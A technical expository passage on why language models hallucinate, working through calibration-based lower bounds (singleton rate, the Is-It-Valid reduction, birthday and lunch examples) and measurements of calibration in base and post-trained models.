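The sum and the maximum are both over unseen statements. With regular facts, every unseen statement has the same chance of being true, which is the expected number of unseen facts divided by |U|. This chance is again at most e^(−s). Whether the model spreads its probability over trillions of unseen statements or puts it all on one, the expected probability on true ones stays within this limit.

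In the lunch example, a calibrated model gives about half of its probability to unseen statements. Even if it avoids every lunch the text has already described, each remaining guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The model therefore gives an expected probability of at most 0.0000005 to new true statements, and the rest of that half to false ones.

Uzunoglu and colleagues call this the pivotal step of the proof. They conclude from it that in a world that satisfies the assumptions, no learning algorithm could make discoveries, meaning state new truths with more than negligible probability. This is plausible for facts like what strangers ate for lunch but clearly wrong for science, where existing knowledge makes some untested ideas much more promising than others.

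Adding the two limits shows that the hallucination rate falls short of M − Mis(g, p) by at most 2e^(−s) on average. The theorem's bound must hold with high probability, so Kalai and Vempala apply Markov's inequality. It states that a nonnegative quantity is at least 1/c times its average with probability at most c. Setting c to 2δ/3 limits the shortfall to 2e^(−s) × 3/(2δ), or 3e^(−s)/δ, with probability at least 1 − 2δ/3.

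They use the remaining δ/3 for the Good–Turing estimate. The one-sided version of the earlier margin simplifies to √(6 ln(6/δ)/N). The chance that either guarantee fails is at most 2δ/3 + δ/3 = δ, which completes the proof of Corollary 1.

### Weaker forms of regularity

Corollary 3 allows any r, provided that r-regular facts and r-regular probabilities hold. Only the sparsity term in the bound changes, becoming 3r × e^(−s)/δ. In the world of lunches r is 2, so the term doubles to 0.0006, and the floor before subtracting miscalibration is still 0.499.

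Corollary 2 drops regular probabilities and keeps only r-regular facts, and this costs far more. The proof can then no longer assume that the source's probability is spread evenly over the unseen statements. All it can use is that a statement's expected probability is no greater than its chance of being true, which is at most r × e^(−s). The loss from coarsening multiplies this by the number of seen statements, which can be as large as N, so the correction becomes

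3r × N × e^(−s)/δ

With the numbers from the main example and r = 1, the correction term is 30,000. This makes the lower bound negative, so any hallucination rate satisfies it. Reducing the correction to 0.01 would require about three trillion falsehoods for every fact. The term also grows with the amount of training text, which seems to leave open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination.

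Das and Srivastava close this gap with a different argument. They assume sparsity in the form of a limit K on the number of facts, together with regular facts, and show that coarsening always leaves unseen statements with at least 1/(K+1) of the missing mass. With probability at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ M/(K+1) − 1/(δ|U|) − Mis(g, p)

This bound depends on N only through the missing mass, but the hallucination rate it guarantees is tiny. With the 144 million facts of the lunch example and a missing mass of 0.5, that rate is about one hallucination in 290 million statements, and even a very small miscalibration would cancel it. So a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at some rate under the weaker assumptions, but a lower bound near the singleton rate still requires regular probabilities.

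### Why the floor can't be much higher

A better proof might conceivably show that calibrated models must hallucinate far more often than the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala rule this out by describing an algorithm that doesn't. It memorises every statement in the training text and calculates the singleton rate GT. When generating, it picks a random unseen statement with probability GT, and otherwise a random memorised one:

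g(y) = GT/|U| if y is unseen

g(y) = (1 − GT)/|O| if y is in the training text

The memorised statements are all true, so this model's hallucination rate is at most GT. The model is also almost calibrated. It assigns at most two different probabilities, one to seen statements and one to unseen ones, so its miscalibration is at most the difference between M and GT. With probability at least 1 − δ, that difference is at most 3√(ln(4/δ)/N), which is 0.0007 for 100 million documents at 99% confidence.

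In the main example, this model hallucinates in at most 50% of its output, which is close to Corollary 1's lower bound of 49.9% minus the miscalibration. The algorithm works in every possible world, so further assumptions about the world can't raise that bound by much.

Kalai and Vempala describe the model in their construction as neither efficient nor a good language model. It is as likely to state a fact that appears once in the training text as one that appears ten thousand times, and it still counts as calibrated because both facts are in the same bin. The construction shows that calibration alone doesn't force a higher hallucination rate, but further requirements, such as predicting text well, might.

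Nor is the singleton rate a ceiling. The uniform model is perfectly calibrated too, and almost everything it generates is false.

### Several types of fact

Corollary 4 covers k types of fact at once, each with its own set of statements, singleton rate and miscalibration. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every type i:

g(Hᵢ) ≥ GTᵢ − Misᵢ(g, p) − 3k × e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6k/δ)/N)

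The proof applies Corollary 1 to each type with a failure probability of δ/k, so that the chance of any failure is at most δ. For ten types with the earlier numbers, the two corrections come to 0.0037.

The rates in this formula are shares of the model's entire output, and GTᵢ is the number of one-off facts of type i divided by the total number of documents. This matters for types that make up a small part of the corpus. Suppose 1% of the 100 million documents describe lunches, and half of those descriptions are one-offs. The singleton rate for lunches is 0.005, and the corrections reduce this to 0.0013. If the model also writes about lunches 1% of the time, at least 13% of its lunch descriptions must be wrong, before any allowance for miscalibration.

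That figure is much weaker than it needs to be. The million lunch documents are independent draws from a source of lunch statements, so Corollary 1 also applies to them as a separate corpus, with miscalibration measured only among lunch statements. The sampling term rises to 0.006 because the corpus is smaller, but the singleton rate is now 0.5, so the lower bound for lunches is 49% minus miscalibration.

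## How do errors in generating text reduce to errors in judging it?

Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers only text generated without a prompt, and only statements whose truth can't be inferred from the training text. But chatbots mostly answer questions, and they also make mistakes in rule-based subjects such as spelling and arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues extended the theory to these cases in 2025 by comparing the task of generating valid text with that of judging whether a given text is valid.

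Judging text looks easier than generating it, because a judge only has to answer yes or no. If a calibrated model generated only valid text, its probabilities could also be used to judge text well, since it would give most valid texts a noticeable probability and give errors a probability of zero. So where judging is hard, a calibrated model must make errors when it generates text. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

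The basic inequality holds with certainty for every base model and every source that produces only valid text, without assuming a world drawn at random. Randomness is introduced only later, when the inequality is applied to birthdays.

### The Is-It-Valid task

Let V be the set of valid outputs and E the set of errors, which together make up a finite set of plausible outputs. As before, p is the source and g is the model. The model's error rate, err, is g(E), the total probability it gives to errors.

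In Is-It-Valid classification, a classifier labels one output at a time as valid or as an error. Each output has a probability of one half of being drawn from the source, where common valid outputs come up more often than rare ones. Otherwise, it is drawn uniformly at random from E. The classifier's error rate, err_iiv, is the probability that it gives the wrong label. A classifier that gives every output the same label is wrong half the time.

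We can turn a language model into a classifier by labeling a text x valid if g(x), the probability the model assigns to x, is greater than 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. This threshold is the probability each error would have if the model generated only errors, all equally often. The classifier needs no further training because the model already assigns a probability to every text.

The inequality is

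err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is no longer a failure probability, as it was in the first theorem. It measures miscalibration at the threshold:

δ = |g(A) − p(A)|

where A is the set of outputs to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. If the model draws 70% of its output from A and the source draws 60%, δ is 0.1. This is a weaker requirement than Kalai and Vempala's. If each of their bins contains outputs of exactly equal probability, A is made up of whole bins, so δ can't exceed their measure of miscalibration. Pretraining also tends to keep δ small.

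The inequality has a factor of 2 because blind guessing gives a classification error of 1/2. If a calibrated model's probabilities do not help distinguish valid outputs from errors, and errors far outnumber valid outputs, the inequality implies that the model's error rate is close to 1.

### The proof

Let B be the set of all outputs that aren't in A, so the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|. The classifier makes a mistake when it accepts an error in A or rejects a valid output in B. The test presents each error with probability 1/(2|E|) and each valid output x with probability p(x)/2. Doubling the total probability of a mistake gives

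2 × err_iiv = |A ∩ E|/|E| + p(B)

The last term can be p(B) rather than p(B ∩ V), because the source never produces an error.

Above the threshold, the model gives every error a probability of more than 1/|E|. Its output therefore includes these errors with a total probability of

g(A ∩ E) ≥ |A ∩ E|/|E|

Below the threshold, the source has probability p(B), and the model has at least p(B) − δ. Valid outputs can take up only a little of the model's share, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors:

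g(B ∩ E) ≥ p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|

Adding these two inequalities gives the bound.

The second case, where the classifier rejects a valid output, contains the main idea. The source produces that output, but the model gives it a low probability. A calibrated model must produce such low-probability outputs about as often as the source does. If there are far more errors than valid outputs, the low-probability outputs it produces can't all be valid.

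### One unseen birthday

Suppose the only question is the birthday of a stranger who doesn't appear in the training text. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. If a model gives every date a probability of 1/365, each date falls just below the threshold. The classifier therefore rejects all of them, which is correct for the 364 false dates and wrong for the true one. Since the true date makes up half of the test, err_iiv is 1/2.

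No date is above the threshold, so A is empty and δ is 0. The bound is then

err ≥ 1 − 1/364 = 0.99725

The model's true error rate is 364/365, or 0.99726. The bound is too low by less than one part in 100,000.

The bound is much looser for an overconfident model. If a model puts 90% of its probability on one wrong date and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the others, δ is 0.9 and the bound is only 0.1, although the model is wrong 99.97% of the time. Subtracting δ allows for the possibility that the model's confidence is justified, so the bound is loose when that confidence is misplaced.

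Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, wrote up a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT in March 2026. The bound there has the same form as in the 2025 paper, and the notes check it on three models that never hallucinate:

- An exact copy of the source has a δ of 0. Its classifier rejects only valid outputs with probabilities of at most 1/|E|. Their total probability is at most |V|/|E|, so the bound is at most zero.
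- A model that always answers "I don't know" rejects every other valid output. If 5% of the source's responses are "I don't know", then 2 × err_iiv is 0.95. But δ is also 0.95, and the two cancel.
- A model that picks uniformly from V also has a δ of 0, provided that V is smaller than E. Its classifier makes no mistakes.

In the last example, V has to include the valid outputs that the training text lacks, although the notes describe it as the training data. A model that only repeats its training text avoids errors by being miscalibrated. To be uniform over all of V, a model would have to assign the same probability to valid outputs it had never seen as to those it had.

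### Adding prompts

In the version with prompts, which Kalai and colleagues call Theorem 1, a prompt c comes from some distribution of prompts and has its own valid responses V_c and errors E_c. The test first draws a prompt. It then presents either the source's response or a uniformly random error for that prompt, with equal probability. The classifier accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/min|E_c|, given the prompt. The result is

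err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

The maximum and minimum are over all prompts, and δ again compares how often the model and the source produce responses above the threshold. The proof follows the same steps as before. Das and Srivastava's own results are for generation without prompts, and they cite this theorem as one way to extend the framework.

The theorem assumes that the training text consists of valid dialogues and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in those dialogues. Kalai and colleagues concede that these assumptions are unrealistic, but they expect more errors when the assumptions don't hold.

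### Birthdays with "I don't know"

Theorem 1 does not determine how large the classification error is. Theorem 2 does so for arbitrary facts. Each prompt has a list of possible answers, such as the 365 dates in a year, and the correct one is chosen uniformly at random, independently for each prompt. In the source, the response to a prompt is either the correct answer or "I don't know", with fixed probabilities that can differ between prompts. Both responses count as valid.

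The singleton rate, sr, is now the number of prompts that the training text answers exactly once, ignoring any "I don't know" responses, divided by the total number of training examples, N. In the earlier sample of ten posts, suppose that Femi's only post and one of Ben's two say "I don't know". Ben now counts as a singleton and Femi no longer does, so the rate is still 3/10. This rate estimates the probability that the next example will answer a question that the training text leaves unanswered.

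Theorem 2 states that, for any training algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The term 2/min|E_c| comes from Theorem 1, and its numerator is 2 because each prompt has two valid responses. For birthdays the term is 2/364, or about 0.0055. It remains to show that 2 × err_iiv is at least about as large as the singleton rate.

The proof reorders the random draws, as Kalai and Vempala's does. Because the correct answers are independent, the ones missing from the training text can be treated as drawn after training, when the model and its classifier are already fixed.

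Suppose that the classifier accepts k of the 365 dates for a person whose birthday is missing, and the true date is then drawn uniformly at random. The probability that the classifier rejects the true date is 1 − k/365, and the expected share of false dates that it accepts is k/365. These add up to 1 whichever dates the classifier accepts. True and false dates each make up half of the test, so the expected classification error for this person is 1/2. After doubling, each person whose birthday is missing contributes their full share of the missing mass.

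This is still only an average, and the classifier could make fewer errors by luck. But if a question is common, the training text almost certainly contains an answer to it. With a million examples, it is very probable that every unanswered question has a probability below 20 in a million. A missing mass of 0.2 must then be spread over at least 10,000 people, and luck largely averages out over that many independent draws. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent terms, limits the probability that the error falls far below its average.

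Theorem 2 avoids the first theorem's large correction for birthdays because it assumes independence, but that assumption can fail. For example, if the training text gives one twin's birthday, the other twin's isn't an independent draw.

### How much data the guarantee needs

The correction (35 + 6 ln N)/√N is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.005 for a billion. It is the sum of two margins, one for error in the singleton rate as an estimate and one for the classifier's correct guesses by chance, rounded up generously to give a simple formula. The table shows the correction next to the sum before rounding. The last column applies the theorem as stated to birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of 0.

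| Training examples | Correction in Theorem 2 | Before rounding up | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.33 | none |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.039 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.005 | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.002 | 18.9% |

For the 100 million birthday statements in the opening example, the guaranteed rate is therefore 18% rather than 20%. With fewer than about 7,900 examples, the correction is greater than 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing, even if every fact appears only once. With a singleton rate of 20%, any guarantee requires about 330,000 examples.

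Models trained on little data don't necessarily hallucinate less. The expected error on a missing birthday is the same however small the training set is, but when the set is small, a particular model's error rate may be far from the average. An experiment with 5,000 invented facts can still test whether falsehoods increase with the singleton rate, but it can't confirm or refute the inequality in Theorem 2.

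### A model that reaches the bound

Theorem 2 also has an upper bound. An efficient algorithm can produce a model with a δ of 0 that, with probability at least 99%, satisfies

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

The algorithm memorises every answer in the training text. For a prompt whose answer isn't in that text, the model outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as the source would, and otherwise picks an answer uniformly at random. In the example with 100 million statements, its error rate is at most 20.1%. The lower bound for a calibrated model is 18.0%, so neither bound can be improved much.

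The algorithm has an advantage over real training because it is given the source's abstention rate for each prompt, including prompts absent from its training data.

This model reproduces the source exactly on every prompt that the training text answers, unlike Kalai and Vempala's construction for the first theorem. On the other prompts, it spreads probability evenly, which is the best prediction possible from that text. The model therefore has the lowest expected cross-entropy possible in this setting, yet it still hallucinates at about the singleton rate. For arbitrary facts of this kind, predicting text well doesn't force a model to hallucinate more than calibration already does.

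### Models too weak for the task

Birthdays are hard to judge because no rule connects them. Learning theorists measure this difficulty by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. Horokh and Rizzo use it to compare birthdays with grammar. If each of N people is paired with one possible birthday, any combination of true and false pairings is conceivable. The VC dimension is therefore at least N, and learning about some of the people doesn't help a model judge the rest. The rules of grammar have a much shorter description and a lower VC dimension, so a model can learn them from far fewer examples.

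Classification can also fail when there is plenty of data, because the model is unable to represent the rule. Let opt(G) be the lowest classification error that any model of a given type can achieve, with any setting of its parameters and any threshold. Theorem 3 concerns prompts with exactly one valid response and at least C possible responses:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

This bound has no term for miscalibration, so it applies equally to models that are badly calibrated. The proof picks a threshold at random between 0 and 1. The classifier then accepts a response with exactly the probability that the model gives to it. On average it wrongly rejects the correct response as often as the model errs. It wrongly accepts a random error at most 1/(C − 1) times as often, because the model's errors are spread over at least C − 1 alternatives. Each kind of output makes up half of the test, so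 the average classification error is at most

½ × err × (1 + 1/(C − 1)) = ½ × err × C/(C − 1)

At least one threshold does no worse than the average, and opt(G) is lower still or equal. Rearranging gives the theorem.

Kalai and colleagues apply it to trigram models. Their example has two prompts, which come up equally often:

- "She lost it and was completely out of"
- "He lost it and was completely out of"

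The possible responses are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model uses only the last two words, which are "out of" in both prompts, so it has to give "her mind" the same probability after each. If that probability is 70%, the model is wrong 30% of the time about the woman and 70% of the time about the man, for an average of 50%. Any other split has the same average. In the theorem, C is 2 and opt(G) is 1/2, since a classifier that can't tell the prompts apart is right about each response after one of them and wrong after the other. The bound is therefore also 1/2. More training text wouldn't help, but a model that uses more of the prompt could get both sentences right.

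Letter counting is a more recent example. As of 2025, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Such models receive a word as tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters, so the spelling is partly hidden from them. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, wrote the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. Assuming the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is a better model for this task.

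That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't apply Theorem 3 the way the trigram example does, because nobody has calculated opt(G) for a modern network on letter counting. The theorem shows that an inadequate type of model must make errors, but the evidence that V3 was inadequate comes from comparing it with R1.

### Questions that are too hard to compute

A model with a suitable design and unlimited examples can still fail if the answer takes too much computation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model asked to decrypt a random message that was encrypted with a secret key. The correct answer follows from a rule, so it is a systematic fact, but secure encryption hides that rule from anyone without the key.

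To do well on the Is-It-Valid task here, a classifier would have to tell a matching pair of message and encrypted text from a mismatched one. If the system is secure, no efficient program does much better than chance. Suppose there are a million possible messages and the best achievable classification error is 49.5%. Theorem 1 then gives

err ≥ 0.99 − 0.000002 − δ

where the small term allows for "I don't know" as a second valid response.

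The argument works because the reduction requires little computation. If a language model can efficiently calculate the probability of a given answer, so can the classifier built from it. A model that decrypted messages correctly could therefore be used to break the encryption efficiently.

### Where the bound is empty

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound for yes/no questions. Each question has one valid answer and one error, so the threshold is 1. No answer can have a probability above 1, so the classifier rejects everything. Then err_iiv is 1/2, δ is 0, and the bound is 1 − 1 = 0 for every possible model. For a model that gives both answers 50% whatever the question, Theorem 3 gives a lower bound of 1/2, which is the model's actual error rate.

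A few such questions can also spoil the bound for others. Theorem 1 divides the largest number of valid responses by the smallest number of errors, so adding a single yes/no question to a million birthday questions raises that ratio to at least 1. Applying the theorem to the birthday questions separately, with δ measured on them alone, avoids this problem.

Having too many errors in E can weaken the bound just as much if most are easy to dismiss. In the stranger's birthday example, suppose E also contains a million other false replies that the model never gives. The threshold falls to about one in a million. The model gives each of the 365 dates a higher probability than that, so the classifier accepts the true date and wrongly accepts only 364 of roughly a million errors. The bound drops from 99.7% to 0.04%, although the model is still wrong 364 times in 365.

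The reduction works in only one direction. A model that classifies poorly must make errors when it generates text, but a model that classifies well may still generate badly, because the test uses random errors rather than the ones the model tends to make. To get a useful bound, E has to consist mainly of errors to which the model assigns about the same probability as the truth. Kalai and colleagues ensure this for birthdays by fixing the format of the answer, so that each fact can be written in only one way. This is harder with open-ended prompts. The bound could be near zero even for a model that writes a narrow range of mostly false biographies, because random false biographies would be easy to reject.

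### Objections to the reduction

In slides for a talk at Stanford, *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Haupt (2025) accepts that δ and |V|/|E| are small but is less sure how convincing the case is that classification is hard. This objection has little force for arbitrary facts, because Theorem 2 proves the difficulty from its assumptions. For other subjects, Haupt has a point. The inequality converts a classification error into a hallucination rate, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* doesn't measure that classification error on realistic questions.

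The theorem distinguishes generating fluent language from generating valid statements by dividing plausible outputs into valid ones and errors. Russ Abbott, commenting on OpenAI's summary of the work, objects that it seems to confuse the two. Pretraining does aim only at fluent language, but the theorem doesn't assume that anyone trained the model to judge validity. It shows what follows about errors if the model's probabilities are a poor guide to validity.

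Another complaint, made in The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, is that hallucinations won't fall meaningfully until models can handle prompts unlike anything in the training text. One example is a reworded riddle about a surgeon, which models answer as if it were the familiar version. Kalai and colleagues also list unfamiliar prompts as a cause of errors, along with falsehoods in the training text, but they don't prove a separate theorem for either. Both could add to the errors that the reduction predicts, so they count against the reduction as a full explanation of hallucination, but not as a lower bound.

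Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, identify limited memory as a cause of hallucination that Theorem 2 leaves out. They consider a closed world, in which every statement missing from the training text counts as false. A model then never has to guess about unseen facts. It only has to recognise the facts it has seen, which it could do perfectly with enough memory.

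Guo and Li calculate how much memory a model needs to tell facts from falsehoods when facts are very rare among plausible statements. To accept every fact and only a share ε of the falsehoods, it needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. That is 10 bits for a share of one in a thousand and 20 bits for one in a million. If there are a million falsehoods for every fact, a model with 10 bits per fact accepts about a thousand falsehoods for each fact.

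Guo and Li also show that when a model has limited memory and reports probabilities, it minimises its average logarithmic loss by giving high confidence to all the facts and the same high confidence to some falsehoods. Forgetting some facts, or being slightly unsure about everything, would use memory less efficiently. They found this tendency in small networks trained on random strings, and in larger language models fine-tuned on invented identifiers and real book numbers.

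These errors occur even when the training text contains every fact, so the singleton rate can't predict them. The reduction barely accounts for them either. If a classifier accepts every fact and one falsehood in a thousand, 2 × err_iiv is only 0.001, so Theorem 1's lower bound on the error rate is at most 0.1%, however often the model generates the falsehoods the classifier accepts.

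## Is calibration what forces the errors, and are real models calibrated?

Both theorems subtract a term for miscalibration from their lower bound on the error rate. If that term is large enough, they guarantee no minimum error rate, even when the training text states many facts only once. The bounds therefore matter in practice only if training produces the kind of calibration they require.

### One threshold or many bins

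Kalai and Vempala (2024) sort statements into many bins by the probability the model gives them, then compare the model with the source across those bins. The 2025 theorem uses δ, which compares the two at a single threshold. If each bin contains statements of exactly equal probability, the 2024 measure is found by taking the absolute difference between how often the model and the source draw from each bin, adding these differences, and halving the total. With just two bins, one above the threshold and one below it, the same formula gives δ.

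Suppose a model draws 50% of its output from its most probable bin, 20% from the next and 30% from the last, while the source draws 30%, 40% and 30%. The 2024 measure is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0), or 0.2. If the 2025 threshold lies between the second and third bins, the model and the source both draw 70% from above it, so δ is 0. This model's miscalibration therefore lowers the 2024 bound by 20 percentage points but doesn't lower the 2025 bound.

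A model can meet both requirements without any knowledge. A model that picks uniformly from all plausible outputs is perfectly calibrated by the 2024 measure. It also has a δ of 0, because it gives each output a probability of 1/(|V| + |E|), which is below the threshold of 1/|E|. Kalai and Vempala count this as an advantage of basing a theorem on calibration, because a learning algorithm with unlimited computation can always achieve calibration but may not get close to the lowest possible cross-entropy.

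They also show that a low cross-entropy doesn't by itself force a model to hallucinate. If a model that hallucinates is changed to output the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise generate text as before, it will hallucinate less than 1% of the time. The new model gives every document at least a hundredth of its old probability, so the average loss rises by at most log 100, or about 4.6, which is small compared with the total loss on a long document.

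The new model is poorly calibrated, though. Suppose the old model recalled birthdays 80% of the time and guessed the other 20%, with everyone mentioned equally often. In the new model, "yay" and the recalled birthdays are above the threshold and make up 99.8% of the output, but only 80% of what the source produces is above it. So δ is 0.198, which reduces the bound to zero.

### Why training should keep δ small

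Removing the "yay" would lower the loss, and Kalai and colleagues generalise this observation. Let A be the set of outputs above the threshold, as before. Multiply the probability of every output in A by a factor s, then divide all probabilities by their new total so that they again add up to one. The loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(A) × log s + log(1 + (s − 1) × g(A))

The term with p(A) is the reduction in loss on the source's outputs that lie in A, and the last term is the increase in loss from dividing by the new total. At s = 1, the derivative is g(A) − p(A), and its absolute value is δ. If δ isn't zero, some small change in s lowers the loss, so the model isn't at a local minimum.

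The formula also gives the size of the reduction in loss. If the model draws 70% of its output from A and the source draws 60%, the best s is 0.64, which lowers the loss by 0.023 per output. In general, the best s lowers the loss by at least 2δ², so if no such rescaling can lower the loss by more than 0.0002, δ is at most 0.01.

The argument also works with prompts if the probabilities are normalized for each prompt separately. It extends to the 2024 measure if every bin gets its own factor. The derivative for a bin is then the difference between how often the model and the source draw from it. But training must now have left no possible gains in any bin, instead of in just one.

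This assumes that the network can approximate the rescaling. A network sets probabilities one token at a time, so to make the outputs in A rarer, it has to adjust the probabilities of the first token according to how likely the finished text is to be in A. Kalai and colleagues limit their claim to models powerful enough to do this.

The optimiser only has to find a model that this particular change can't improve, not the best possible model. However, the argument uses the average loss over the source, while training minimises the average loss over a sample. A model that has memorised its training text may have the lowest possible loss on that text, yet its δ is as large as the missing mass.

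Developers guard against this by checking the loss on held-out text and stopping training before it rises. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses this practice to explain why language models are better calibrated than many image classifiers. Developers of classifiers care mainly about the number of mistakes, so they often continue training after the held-out loss starts to rise.

### GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions

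The best-known measurement is from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and both theoretical papers reprint it. OpenAI compared GPT-4's probabilities for the answers A, B, C and D with how often those answers were correct. The two matched well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning.

This was early evidence that post-training can damage calibration, but it doesn't measure what the theorems require, as Kalai and Vempala point out in their caption. A multiple-choice question supplies the alternatives, so the model only has to divide its probability among four letters. If the probability of each letter matches how often it is correct, δ is close to zero on that test. That is weak evidence about a model that has to produce its own answer from hundreds of dates or a million possible lunches. The 2025 bound would also be weak on the test itself, because it subtracts a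 third when each question has only three wrong answers.

### Calibration over meanings

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Preetum Nakkiran and five colleagues at Apple tested calibration on open-ended questions. They drew 50 answers to each question from a model and grouped them by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, among questions where its confidence is 70%, the most common answer is correct 70% of the time.

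They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Small models were as well calibrated as large ones, although earlier studies of multiple-choice tests had found that calibration improved with size.

Many post-trained models were overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers with the cross-entropy loss were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, which was also trained on preferences between answers, was much worse. This suggests that calibration depends on the training objective, and that post-training doesn't inevitably destroy it.

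The researchers also proved a counterpart of the derivative argument. A model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of a certain kind can lower its loss. One such adjustment might make every wording of the top answer less likely whenever the model's confidence is 70%. They showed that a network can make these adjustments word by word with little extra computation if it can predict what its answer will mean. The derivative argument left open what a network can represent, and this result partly fills that gap. It remains a conjecture that pretraining finds all the adjustments that are easy to learn.

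The conjecture implies that calibration should fail when a model works through a problem before answering, because the model can't predict its answer in advance. In mathematics, base models that reasoned step by step were miscalibrated, as expected. They were underconfident, in that their most common answer was nearly always right but made up a much smaller share of the 50 attempts. In another test, on school mathematics, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

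These results are much closer to the theorems than GPT-4's exam is, but they concern only the most common answer. Suppose a model puts 30% on one birthday, which is right 30% of the time, and 7% on each of ten other dates, which are never right. The model is perfectly calibrated by this test. But it puts all its probability on these eleven dates, each above the threshold of 1/364, while the source draws from them only 30% of the time, so δ is 0.7.

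The researchers explain that they don't test all the answers together because, with many possible meanings, full calibration is infeasible even to estimate and involves too many adjustments for a model to learn from samples. This is a reason to doubt that real models satisfy the 2024 many-bin requirement exactly. The single adjustment behind δ is much simpler, so the same reasoning makes a small δ plausible for base models. A developer who could calculate the probability of each statement could estimate δ directly from just two numbers, the share of source texts above the threshold and the share of generated texts above it.

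More recent measurements cover finished products. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also drew 50 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. They picked the most common answer from half of the sample and used its share of the other half as the model's confidence, because using the same half for both would overstate that confidence. The table gives their results on SimpleQA and PopQA, two sets of factual questions. PopQA includes many obscure people and things. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over ten bands of confidence.

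| Model | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: calibration error | PopQA: correct | PopQA: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.18 | 40% | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.35 | 51% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.17 | 51% | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 23% | 0.35 | 41% | 0.30 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.51 | 39% | 0.47 |

On SimpleQA, Claude's average confidence was about 84%, but it was right 48% of the time. Wang and colleagues didn't test the base versions of these models, so the table can't show how much of the error came from post-training, but it does show that the calibration assumption fits base models much better than the chatbots people use.

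### Errors with and without calibration

Calibration alone doesn't force errors, since a model that copies the source exactly is calibrated and makes none. The 2025 bound also requires that the model's probabilities poorly separate valid outputs from errors.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use "discrimination" to mean the ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They stress that calibration doesn't imply discrimination. For example, a model that has 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are correct. They reviewed earlier measurements of how often a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one. Chance would give 50%, and realistic factual questions mostly gave 70% to 85%. These measurements compare answers that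 models actually gave, while the 2025 theorem uses random errors, so the figures can't be used in its bound. They do suggest that imperfect discrimination is common even where calibration is good.

Calibration is also not necessary for these errors. Suppose a chatbot recalls the right birthday for 80% of the people it is asked about, and for each of the others always gives the same guessed date. Its confidence is 100% in every answer, so δ is about 0.2 and the 2025 bound is zero. Yet it is wrong about 19.9% of the time, the same rate as a calibrated model that spreads its guesses over the whole year.

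### Innovation instead of calibration

Both models in this example state birthdays that their training text doesn't contain. Das and Srivastava call this property innovation and build their theory on it. A model's innovation rate is g(U), the total probability it gives to statements absent from the training text.

As in their bound for calibrated models, they assume regular facts and a limit K on the number of facts, but they do not assume regular probabilities or place any condition on the model's calibration.

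One direction is certain. Since no falsehood occurs in the training text, a model that hallucinates must innovate. The other direction holds with high probability. If g(U) is greater than zero, then

Pr[g(H) > 0 | training text] ≥ 1 − K/|U|

This holds because at most K of the |U| unseen statements are true, and all are equally likely to be. Any unseen statement the model can produce is therefore true with probability at most K/|U|, and if it is false, producing it is a hallucination.

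Das and Srivastava call innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination because a model could, by luck, produce only unseen statements that are true. In the world of lunches, the probability of such luck is at most about two in a million. This figure uses their version of the bound for r-regular facts, which multiplies K/|U| by r.

A model that innovates once in a trillion outputs would satisfy this theorem, so they also bound the rate. For any failure probability γ between K/|U| and 1, with probability at least 1 − γ,

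g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(γ|U|))

On average, at most K/|U| of the model's innovation falls on true statements, and an argument like Markov's inequality turns this average into a high-probability bound. In the lunch example, with r = 2, at least 99.98% of the innovation is false at 99% confidence. A model that describes unseen lunches in 30% of its output must therefore hallucinate in at least 29.99% of its output, whether or not it is calibrated.

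This bound becomes empty as γ approaches K/|U|. For that case there is a second one, which holds with probability at least 1 − K/|U|:

g(H) ≥ g(U)/(K + 1)

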